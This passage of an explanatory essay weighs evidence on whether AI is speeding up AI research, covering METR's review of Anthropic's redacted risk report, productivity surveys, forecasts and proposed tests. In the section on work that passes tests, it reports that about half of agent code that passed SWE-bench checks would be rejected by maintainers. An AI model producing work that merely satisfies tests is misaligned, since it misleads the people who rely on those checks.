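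The public scores don't show a second acceleration of that size. Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of nearly 16 points a year, which is slightly above the trend but well short of double.

The scores are not precise enough to rule out a moderate change. Epoch AI's range for Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, runs from 151.5 to 158.4, a spread equal to about half a year of progress. More frequent releases can also look like faster progress if a chart keeps the record flat between releases, even when the technology improves at the same speed. Epoch checked for this by also drawing straight lines between the record-setting models, and reached the same broad conclusions. The same check would be worth making at Anthropic, which finished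 three unreleased models within about four months.

A steady delay between training and release wouldn't keep the doubling hidden inside the companies for long. If Anthropic always released its models six months after finishing them, outsiders would see the same acceleration six months late. Some of the progress since October 2025 should therefore be public by now. A growing delay could hide more of it, and safety concerns may well cause companies to hold models back for longer.

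The public index could also stay on trend while Anthropic speeds up, because it records only the best model from any company. If Anthropic starts from behind, its gains may not show until it takes the lead. The two indices also use different benchmarks, so a company that improves fastest at programming could accelerate on one and not the other. The public scores are good evidence that AI as a whole hadn't doubled its pace by September 2026, but weaker evidence about Anthropic alone.

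Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* found that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year throughout, and Anthropic about 10-fold, so the total sped up largely because Anthropic became a larger part of it. Todd thinks the real test will come once Anthropic earns most of the revenue and its rising share can no longer lift the average.

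### Agents on ordinary research work

Benchmarks consist of tasks that somebody has already written down clearly, with a way to mark the answer. OpenAI has instead estimated how often its agents succeed at tasks from its own research:

| Time a person would need | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

AI agents' success rates on real research tasks are still low. Early in the year, Opus 4.6 succeeded half the time at 12-hour tasks of the kind METR uses, but in October OpenAI's agents failed slightly more than half of real tasks of two to four hours. Research inside a company involves unwritten knowledge, unfamiliar code and unclear goals, and METR's tasks involve much less of all three.

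In September, Naam read OpenAI's figures for real research tasks as flat. In November, he reported in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of task at which OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time had grown far more slowly between June and October than AI 2027 or extrapolations of METR's chart had predicted, and that the gap was widening. He takes this gap as evidence that forecasters have been measuring the wrong thing.

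Progress between OpenAI's March and October figures doesn't look slow, though. In both months, the success rate fell by 10 or 11 percentage points each time task length doubled. Over the seven months, the success rate at each length rose by 22 or 23 points. That gain is equivalent to about two doublings of task length, or one every three and a half months. METR's original study of time horizons had found a doubling about every seven months.

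Both readings can be correct, because they concern different parts of the same curve. Agents may be getting much better at long tasks that they used to fail almost every time, while still failing short ones too often to reach 80%. Some short tasks go wrong for reasons that have little to do with length, such as an instruction that only a colleague would understand. Naam's stricter standard is more relevant to forecasting full automation, since a laboratory can't leave work to an agent that fails half the time. The lower standard may be better for measuring how much AI helps, because a researcher who can quickly spot a bad result still gains from the good ones.

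OpenAI's sample may change as well. When agents improve, researchers give them harder jobs, so a steady success rate could hide progress. The company also makes these estimates itself, and outsiders cannot repeat them.

#### Work that passes the test and still isn't good enough

METR tested how much an automatic check can miss by asking maintainers of software projects to review code that recent agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real programming problems. All of the code had passed the benchmark's tests, but the maintainers would have rejected about half of it, according to the summary in METR's *Notes*.

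Counting unusable solutions as passes distorts estimates of agents' ability more than estimates of how fast they are improving. If half of all passing solutions were unusable both last year and this year, the benchmark would overstate agents' ability but still measure their rate of improvement correctly. It would exaggerate that rate only if the unusable share had grown, for example because companies had trained their models harder on the tests. There is some evidence that progress isn't confined to programming. METR's *Featured Research* describes generally similar rates of improvement across nine benchmarks in fields such as mathematics, robotics and self-driving. But these are benchmarks too, so they can't show how agents would perform without a clear goal.

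Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents less guidance in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, the study Salvaggio cited. They took the research questions from unpublished papers. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all of the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. Rerunning one project with GPT-5.6 Sol gave a similar result, so the failure probably wasn't specific to one company's model.

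Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate, since agents that succeeded 30% of the time would still fail at both about half the time. The cases are more useful for showing where the agents failed. If engineering was no longer the difficulty, the weak point was judging which results were worth having. The AECI's checkable tasks barely test that judgment, and Anthropic's researchers still make it themselves, so the two rejections are compatible with everything METR found.

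#### Counting discoveries

Another approach is to count discoveries, regardless of how the work was done. In August 2026, Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR checked public records to see whether discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms were accelerating. These records have an advantage over benchmarks because nobody can train a model on a theorem that no one has proved yet, and a security flaw in widely used software matters whether or not it appears on a test.

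Counts of discoveries have their own problems. One theorem may matter as much as a thousand others. A new tool can also produce a burst of discoveries, then a decline once it has solved the problems within its reach, so a rise over a few months may not last. A record that ends in August 2026 also omits OpenAI's Millennium Prize result from September. Discoveries about algorithms are the most relevant to self-improvement, but companies have strong reasons to keep their best ones secret, so a flat public record could mean either that little was happening or that the companies had stopped publishing.

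### What researchers think AI does for them

In early 2025, METR ran a trial to test whether AI made experienced programmers faster. Sixteen developers worked on open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster.

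The trial is now history as a measurement of AI. In an update from February 2026, METR (2026) reported new results with later tools:

| Group | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Developers from the first trial | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| Newly recruited developers | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

Taking 18% less time means working about 22% faster. Both intervals include no change, but METR thinks AI probably did speed these developers up by late 2025, and by more than it measured. Some developers and tasks had dropped out of the experiment, and AI may have helped these most, since someone who relies on AI every day has little reason to join a study that might forbid it.

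The first trial still matters because the developers knew their projects well and had just done the work, yet they were wrong about whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down. Even if the newest models are far more useful, people may be no better at judging how useful they are.

#### From 2 times to 12

Anthropic staff's estimates of their gains from using the company's models have risen quickly. Heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5 reported a median gain of 2 times and a mean of more than 3 in late 2025, according to a post by the LessWrong user wunan. For Mythos Preview, the figure was about 4. The Indian Express reports a figure of about 12 for the most capable internal model in October, double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

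The wording of these surveys can be read in different ways. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a stricter meaning for the earlier figure. Under this definition, a fourfold speed-up means that Anthropic would value its AI as much as having every technical employee work four times as fast without AI, including in meetings, thinking and writing as well as programming. Redwood considers it very unlikely that the models had this effect. Someone who answers "four times" may be thinking of the tasks they gave to AI that week, many of which they wouldn't have done without it.

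METR treats the 12-fold figure as very weak evidence because it comes from informal Slack polls that staff answered with little effort. In May, METR had raised similar objections to a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic report (METR, 2026). It found that the survey provided little information because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and their presentation may have influenced the answers.

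A 12-fold gain in individual productivity wouldn't contradict METR's estimate, even if it were true. With labour counting for a third of research effort, as in the older estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, research effort would rise only by:

12^(1/3) ≈ 2.3

The two figures agree surprisingly well, but their agreement doesn't confirm much. The same formula turns a 6-fold gain into 1.8, which fits almost as well, so the estimate could be wrong by half and still agree with METR.

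Workers elsewhere report smaller gains. METR (2026) asked technical workers how much AI tools had increased the value of what they produced around March 2026. The 349 who answered reported a median gain of 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question, though METR gives reasons to doubt even these numbers.

OpenAI asked its researchers a better question. It wanted to know what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. In answer to separate questions, the median researcher would have traded 30% of the team's computing power or 40% of its staff. If a team with agents and 60% of its people is worth as much as a full team without agents, each remaining person must be doing the work of:

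1 / 0.6 ≈ 1.7 people

This is still an opinion about a hypothetical trade, but people may think harder about losing four colleagues in ten than about a number in a poll. The figure is also far below 12. Differences between the two companies' tools may explain part of the gap, but the wording of the questions probably explains more.

Spending is another sign of how much researchers value the help. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, 62% more than in September, and the heaviest users, the top tenth, each used at least $23,000 worth a day. But OpenAI pays less than list price for its own models, and spending reflects how much work agents attempt, so an agent that fails three times before succeeding costs more than one that succeeds at once.

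### What can be learned from counting code

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 each engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as before, but warned that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The company says it doesn't reward people for the number of lines they write, so staff had no obvious reason to inflate the figure. But the figure would still be inflated if a model used more lines than a person would for the same task.

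Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to infer research output from code output. Kwa assumed that each line of code was as good and as concise as before 2025, and applied standard economic models of how people divide their time. All of the models implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled what an individual researcher at Anthropic produces. Kwa warns at the start of the note that others at METR disagree, and that Claude had checked the mathematics but no second human had.

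A simple model shows how the inference works. Suppose that a researcher spends a share s of their time on code and the rest on everything else, and that total output is:

output = code^s × other work^(1−s)

If the researcher keeps dividing their time in the same way and AI multiplies the code by eight, output rises by a factor of 8^s:

| Share of time on code | Gain in output from 8 times the code | Gain if half of the new lines are padding |
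|---|---|---|
| One half | 2.8 times | 2.0 times |
| One third | 2.0 times | 1.6 times |
| One tenth | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |

An eightfold increase in code could therefore mean a large gain in research or a very small one, depending on how much of the job was coding to begin with and how much of the new code is useful.

The formula also assumes that extra code can partly make up for a lack of other work. The LessWrong discussion of Kwa's argument considers what happens if it can't. Suppose every project needs a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of thinking, and each takes half of a researcher's time. If coding became instant, the researcher could finish twice as many projects and would write twice as much code. Writing eight times as much would mean writing code the projects didn't need. So Anthropic's engineers must be writing code they wouldn't have bothered with before, such as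 extra tests, temporary tools or charts they look at once. This code has some value, but probably less than the same amount of code that people used to write by hand.

Even a reliable measure of one researcher's productivity wouldn't show how fast the company is progressing, because a person who gets twice as much done may spend the extra time on ideas that have to wait for the same chips. Kwa's result is about individuals, so it is compatible with METR's lower figures for Anthropic as a whole.

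The main measurements compare as follows:

| Measure | Source | Value | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of Anthropic's index since October 2025 | METR | 1.9 times the earlier rate | Mostly tasks that are easy to check |
| Same index with every developer's models | Bot Mutiny, on METR's report | 1.4 times | Mixes companies that may train for benchmarks differently |
| Anthropic's overall pace | METR | About 2 times (1.3 to 3) | Depends on evidence the public can't see |
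| Best score on the public index, August 2025 to September 2026 | Epoch AI | Nearly 16 points a year, against a trend of 14 | Leaves out unreleased models |
| Success on 2-to-4-hour research tasks | OpenAI | 23% in March, 46% in October | The company's own estimate |
| Agents' answers to open research questions | Kirgis and colleagues | Both rejected | Only two projects |
| Time developers took with AI | METR | 19% more in early 2025, later 4% to 18% less | Old tools, and people dropped out of the later trial |
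| Value of technical workers' output | METR | 1.4 to 2 times | Self-reported |
| Staff productivity at Anthropic | The Indian Express | About 12 times | Quick, informal polls |
| Code merged per engineer at Anthropic | Anthropic | 8 times | Counts lines, whatever they are worth |

### The evidence Anthropic kept private

Anthropic published its own estimate in August, before METR had finished. In its risk report, the company acknowledged that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) noted that Anthropic had become less confident in this judgement because its models were reaching the maximum scores on its most concrete tests.

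METR also read a private version of the report, in which Anthropic sounded less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate of the acceleration was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but called it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

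A difference of 0.03 is meaningless when the uncertainty runs from 1.3 to 3, but it mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets an early-warning threshold for the acceleration of AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also told readers that the public report had understated the acceleration.

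Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what causes the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. That worry is sensible if AI really is accelerating research, but that is also the case in which it matters most that the public can check the claim, and the redactions make this harder.

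Mowshowitz infers that the unpublished evidence makes a stronger case for acceleration than the published part. That may be true, since METR found the unpublished evidence more informative. But METR says that much of it has several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic are unsure how to combine them. METR's understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the eleven weeks. Someone who saw all the evidence might reach a higher or lower estimate than METR's.

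McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stands against its safety policy. OpenAI wants the law to require every AI laboratory to report such measures. METR's latest work on public models doesn't supply the missing measurements, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure.

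Naam says he used hardly any data from Anthropic because it has published less about everyday use than OpenAI and Google. The best public evidence for a doubling therefore comes from benchmarks at Anthropic, while the best evidence against rapid progress comes from ordinary work at OpenAI and Google. If Anthropic published how often its agents succeed at its researchers' daily tasks, and OpenAI published index scores for its unreleased models, outsiders could begin to tell whether the evidence conflicts because the companies differ or only because they measure different things.

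## Whether evidence has changed anyone's mind

Critics who compare this dispute to a religious quarrel imply that new data won't change people's positions and that discussion won't bring the sides closer. We can check both claims, because several forecasters publish dated estimates and revise them, and researchers have brought people with opposite views together and recorded what happened.

### What discussion has achieved

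Discussion alone has changed few minds. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on *Overcoming Bias* in 2008 and later in person (according to Econlib, the transcript starts on page 431 of the free book), but neither persuaded the other. In 2014 Hanson published a post called "I Still Don't Get Foom" ("foom" is slang for a sudden takeoff). But two people who have publicly defended opposite views for years are especially hard to persuade, so their failure to agree is weak evidence about everyone else.

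The Forecasting Research Institute has run two larger tests. Both concerned the danger from AI in general, so they bear only indirectly on recursive self-improvement. In the first, a tournament that ran from June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters (people with an outstanding record on earlier forecasting questions) and 80 experts made predictions, discussed them and revised them. Months of discussion barely narrowed the gap between the superforecasters and the AI experts. At the end, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3%.

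The second was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. For eight weeks in 2023, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who weren't discussed the chance that it would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Their median estimates changed as follows:

| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Worried | 25% | 20% |
| Unworried | 0.10% | 0.12% |

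A very large gap remained between the two groups. Nearly all of the change in percentage points came from the worried group, but the odds changed by similar proportions, falling by a quarter in the worried group and rising by a fifth in the other.

The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might bring their views closer together. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of 20. One reason is that much of their disagreement was about timing. The two groups agreed much more about the distant future. Over the next thousand years, the worried group put the chance that AI would do humanity severe harm at 40%, and the unworried group put it at 30%. People who differ about the second half of the century can't expect to learn much from events before 2030.

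Discussion has been more useful for showing where people disagree. In November 2025, people behind AI 2027 and "AI as Normal Technology" published a joint statement in the magazine *Asterisk*. They agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until somebody built strong general AI, which would not be normal if it arrived in the near future. They also agreed that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should watch for one. They still disagreed about how soon any of this might happen, which is a narrower dispute than the titles of their essays suggest.

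### Agreeing on what would count as evidence

A survey about AI research itself gave a more hopeful result. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters whether AI progress would at least triple in speed before 2029. METR (2025) defined progress as growth in effective compute, which combines larger training runs with better algorithms. If a company uses twice the computing power and its new algorithms need only half as much for the same result, effective compute has risen fourfold. Progress would count as three times as fast if effective compute grew as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

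The median expert gave a threefold acceleration a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%. Both groups were then asked to imagine that AI had outperformed human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts' median hardly changed, at 20.5%, but the superforecasters' rose to 18%, which narrowed the gap from 12 points to 2.5. Such a result would probably raise the sceptics' estimates, but it would give the experts very little new information about whether the acceleration was coming.

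Other imagined results were less useful. Neither group expected to learn much if AI beat people at RE-Bench, METR's set of day-long research tasks, because many of them already expected that by 2027. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the expert group would have thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not. Some superforecasters would have remained much more sceptical, because they were more willing to trust AI's performance on a hard project than other people's opinion of it.

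With 18 participants, these medians could easily have come out differently, and METR calls the results only suggestive. But they contradict the idea that no evidence could bring the two sides together.

What has happened since doesn't match either group's imagined sequence very well. METR now thinks Anthropic has doubled its pace, though AI hasn't yet shown that it can beat researchers at month-long projects. A doubling is still a long way from the survey's threshold. If progress used to be worth an eightfold increase in computing power each year, a threefold acceleration would make it worth:

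8 × 8 × 8 = 512-fold a year

Anthropic's recent gains on its own index correspond to about 50-fold.

### Forecasts that moved

The AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, has revised its forecasts more openly than almost anyone else. It uses three milestones, the first two for AI research. An automated coder exists when a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A superhuman AI researcher exists when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human team without AI. The third milestone, top-expert-dominating AI, covers virtually everything that experts do.

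The AI Futures Project's first big revision after AI 2027 came in December 2025, when *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's earlier model had, in significant part because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before full automation. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the forecast earlier again, under the subtitle "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their expected dates were slightly earlier and that they felt more confident in them.

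METR's report of 5 November had a much larger effect. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and that the report was the biggest single reason. Lifland's median estimate had been about 2030.

Christiano also became more worried that month. He had argued against Yudkowsky that AI would improve gradually, but in Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026) he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers didn't slow down. In 2013, Häggström had called himself agnostic about an intelligence explosion. The day after Christiano's estimate, he wrote in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026) that he was shortening his timelines again.

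The table lists these forecasts with those of Clark and Patel, who also came to expect rapid progress during 2026.

| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* | December 2025 | Full automation of coding 3 to 5 years later than in the AI 2027 model | Later |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, in the AI Futures Project's update | April 2026 | Automated coder by mid-2028 (median), previously late 2029 | Sooner, before METR's report |
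| Jack Clark | 2026 | More than 60% chance that AI can build its successor unaided by the end of 2028 | Sooner, before METR's report |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, in the model behind Lifland and colleagues' update | August 2026 | 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 | Slightly sooner, before METR's report |
| Lifland and colleagues | 10 November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027; 35% to 65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 | Much sooner, mainly because of METR's report |
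| Paul Christiano, to Patel | 16 November 2026 | About a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, without a slowdown | Sooner, after METR's report |
| Häggström | 17 November 2026 | Monumental changes possible within months rather than years | Sooner, after METR's report |
| Dwarkesh Patel | November 2026 | Superintelligence by 2030, previously most of a decade away | Sooner, with mathematics as his main evidence |

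The December revision moved the group away from its most famous prediction and made its warnings sound less urgent. The group would have had no reason to publish the revision if its members were only defending a creed.

#### Whether they moved too far

Changing your mind is only good if you change it by about the right amount. The AI Futures Project's model had not predicted anything like METR's result. Lifland and colleagues took the report to mean that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would. Even the most aggressive version of their August forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

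When someone reports an event that had a 4% chance under a model, either the model or the report may be wrong. Suppose METR had a 50% chance of reporting a speed-up of this size if it was real, and a 10% chance if it wasn't. The report should then raise the probability that the speed-up was real from 4% to about 17%. To raise it to 50%, the report would have to be 24 times as likely if the speed-up was real as if it wasn't. METR's access to Anthropic might justify a ratio that large, but METR wouldn't have been surprised by a much smaller speed-up.

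The model's 4% probably understated what the group believed, since they knew the model was crude and they had other evidence as well. They also tried several ways of extending recent trends:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher expected |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
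| Extend Anthropic's chart of how many research tasks AI has taken over | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing benefit from each point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only those runs of the group's own model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several depend on Anthropic's account of itself or on METR's study of Anthropic. If the company overestimated how much AI helped, the dates in several rows would all be too early. The last method is the most sensitive to such an error because it keeps only the fastest few per cent of the model's simulated futures, which naturally reach the milestone soon. When the group also required a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May, the expected date moved later.

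Lifland and colleagues admitted they couldn't yet explain why their model had failed. That is a good reason to treat their new dates cautiously, but the old dates came from the same model and are no more trustworthy.

The other revisions in November aren't fully independent either. Häggström cited Christiano's interview as new support for his view, so his change of mind adds little to Christiano's. Christiano said in public lectures that the past three to six months had alarmed people who follow the field closely. He also warned that nobody has a quantitative model or a set of similar past events for calculating the risk. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, called any such number someone's subjective opinion.

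His new estimate doesn't necessarily mean he has abandoned his old theory that AI would be mediocre at improving itself before it was great at it. He could still believe in that order but expect the later stages much sooner than he used to.

#### The people who didn't move

Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that some sceptical observers partly changed their minds after METR's report. Others didn't, including one who objected that the report "is missing too much". Later in the same month, OpenAI published richer data about its own research. It found only a small increase in its rate of progress on a measure similar to METR's, and critics of the intelligence explosion felt vindicated.

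If people adopt whichever report suits them, the comparison with politics is fair. But a doubtful person should move by fewer percentage points than an undecided one, even if both weigh the evidence properly. Suppose a piece of evidence is twice as likely to appear if an intelligence explosion is near as if it isn't. Someone who began at 50% should go to 67%, someone at 10% to 18%, and someone at 1% to only 2%. A sceptic who barely moves may have taken the evidence as seriously as an undecided person who moves a lot.

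Naam takes METR's evidence seriously. He reports its estimate and its judgement that AI probably caused most of the acceleration, then offers other explanations. He says much of Anthropic's publicly visible improvement came from catching up with the leaders, and Garicano and Imas think increased spending could explain much of the rest. He also asks forecasters to revise their views in light of data from OpenAI and Google. His argument is about which evidence is better, and further evidence could settle it.

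### How earlier forecasts scored

Forecasters have tended to underestimate how fast AI would improve on tests and overestimate how soon it would become useful at ordinary work.

The Forecasting Research Institute later checked the near-term predictions from its 2022 tournament. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and AI experts had given them 24.6%. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. One of the four outcomes was a gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

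AI 2027 made the opposite mistake about how much AI would help programmers. In a review of its 2025 predictions, the AI Futures Project said it had set the early-2025 speed-up too high, partly because METR's trial with experienced developers hadn't come out yet. By late 2025, the group thought the speed-up was about what it had originally estimated for the start of that year, which put progress on this measure more than half a year behind the scenario.

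Eleven months later, the same group calculated that AI's effect on the pace of research was five months ahead of the story. Part of this reversal may be real, since both METR and Anthropic think AI's contribution grew during 2026. But the first comparison measured how much faster programmers worked, while the second measured how fast one company's models gained points on an index, so the two results don't form a single trend.

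#### Long tasks on tests and at work

AI 2027's predictions about task length have been less accurate. It predicted that by now AI could do software tasks that take a person months. According to Naam, AI at OpenAI succeeds 80% of the time on real research tasks that take a person about 16 minutes, after he adjusts for instructions that were unclear or impossible to follow. At Google the figure is about nine minutes. Estimates that convert capability-index scores into task lengths are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google, and those in AI 2027's original scenario were more than 100 times too long.

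The scenario had warned that tasks in a benchmark might be easier than tasks of the same length at work, as Naam acknowledges. METR also bases its times on generally skilled programmers, and an expert who already knows a project can finish a task much faster, perhaps ten times as fast. Even after allowing for both differences, a large error remains.

A hundredfold error is about seven doublings, so how much it matters depends on how quickly AI's task lengths are growing. Seven doublings take about two years if task length doubles every three and a half months, and about four years if it doubles every seven. Naam thinks growth at the 80% level is slower than the forecasts assume, which would make the delay longer. If the growth continues, forecasters who are badly wrong about what AI can do today could still be only a few years off about when it will automate research.

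#### What the end of 2027 will show

Several of the new forecasts can be checked soon, but a single miss will be only weak evidence. Suppose one person gives superintelligence a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year and a sceptic gives it 1%. If it doesn't arrive, the evidence favours the sceptic by only about 1.5 to 1, because the sceptic gave that outcome a 99% chance and the first person gave it 67%. If it does arrive, the evidence favours the first person by 33 to 1, but there may be little time left to use the answer. Smaller, more frequent tests would do more to reduce disagreement before then.

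### Tests that both sides could accept

Cunningham and colleagues list data that companies could publish without revealing how their models work. One of the most useful items would be the share of research spending that goes to running AI to do research. Nobody outside the companies has data on this.

The reason this number is so informative is that a company that spends its money sensibly reveals what each input is worth to it. If running AI takes 10% of the research budget, then 1% more AI labour should add about 0.1% to research effort. A better model is also worth a certain amount of extra AI labour. An older study that Cunningham and colleagues cite implies that one more point on Epoch's index is worth about as much as running 16% to 35% more AI. Combining the two gives:

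loop gain = r × 6.5 × γ × S

S is the share of the budget spent on running AI. γ (gamma) measures the value of a better model and lies between 0.15 and 0.3, which correspond to the 16% and 35%. The 6.5 converts gains in algorithmic efficiency into points on the index, and r is again the return to research effort. Setting the loop gain to 1 shows how large S would have to be for the loop to sustain itself:

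| r | Share needed if γ = 0.15 | Share needed if γ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Impossible (over 100%) | 64% |
| 1.0 | Impossible (just over 100%) | 51% |
| 2.1 | 49% | 24% |

If a company spent 10% of its research budget on running AI, with r at 1 and γ at 0.3, the loop gain would be about 0.2, close to Naam's estimate. If that share rose to 50% within a year, his estimate would be hard to defend. It may be rising fast, since OpenAI has been quickly moving its research computing into running coding models.

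The test has weaknesses. A company that overestimates AI will spend too much on it, so the share depends on what managers believe about AI as well as on the facts. The estimates of γ come from two separate studies of older models, and someone would need to repeat that work. But the two sides could agree on the formula before seeing the number, which would make the number harder to explain away.

#### Comparing two models on the same work

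Most surveys and trials measure how much AI helps compared with having no AI, but the strength of the self-improvement loop depends on how much more research people get done when their AI improves. Cunningham and colleagues propose measuring this with a randomised trial. A laboratory could give some teams its newest model and others a model from a few months earlier, then compare what they achieved.

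To meet their threshold of 15% per point on the index, teams whose model was five points better would have to get just over twice as much done. If they got only 20% more done, the loop would be far below the threshold. Managers might dislike keeping their best model from half their staff, and people assigned the older one might drop out, as some developers did in METR's later trial. A company could reduce both problems by running the trial for a few weeks just before it gave the new model to everyone.

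Another option is to repeat Kirgis and colleagues' experiment with more projects, each as long as those in METR's survey. The two failures were only about five times as likely under a sceptic's forecast that agents would succeed 10% of the time as under an optimist's forecast of 60%. Five successes in ten projects would be about 135 times as likely under the optimist's forecast as under the sceptic's. The researchers grading the papers should not know which ones came from AI.

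The AI Futures Project's milestones can also be made into a survey question, since a company reaches them when it would rather give up its human staff than its AI. OpenAI asked researchers a milder version, how much of their team they would trade for their coding agents, and the median answer was 40%. Repeating the question every quarter would show whether the number was rising towards 100% in 2027, as the group's forecast implies, or levelling off because some of the work still needed people.

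#### Who decides whether a test has been passed

Two sides can agree on a threshold in advance and still disagree about whether somebody has crossed it. Anthropic and METR had both seen the private data, yet they judged Anthropic's early-warning threshold differently. A useful test therefore has to specify the threshold, the measurement, the models it covers and how to treat an uncertain result.

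Persuading people also takes a judge whom both sides trust. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic offered a job to a co-author of METR's report during the project. The co-author declined, and METR's new policy would require anyone who receives such an offer to withdraw from the work. METR has also acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. None of this shows that its estimate is wrong, but a sceptic has to rely on METR's judgement of the redacted evidence. Laws that gave several independent auditors access to such evidence would help to persuade people as well as protect them.

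#### The disagreement that would remain

Even a perfect measurement of research speed would leave much of the dispute unresolved. In its survey, METR also asked experts and superforecasters how likely extreme effects on society were, such as a year in which the world's energy use doubled or halved, or a disaster on the scale of Covid. The experts' median estimate was over 18% for each effect, and the superforecasters' was under 0.5%. Both groups gave higher estimates when asked to assume that AI progress had become three or even ten times as fast, but the gap did not close.

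The experts generally assumed that a threefold acceleration would mean general AI, and that general AI would transform how much energy the world uses. The superforecasters were divided about the first assumption and doubted the second, because they expected physical limits and human intervention to hinder such a change. Researchers would have to test this disagreement with evidence from outside the laboratories, such as how quickly companies build power stations and whether firms that adopt the best models produce much more than firms that don't.
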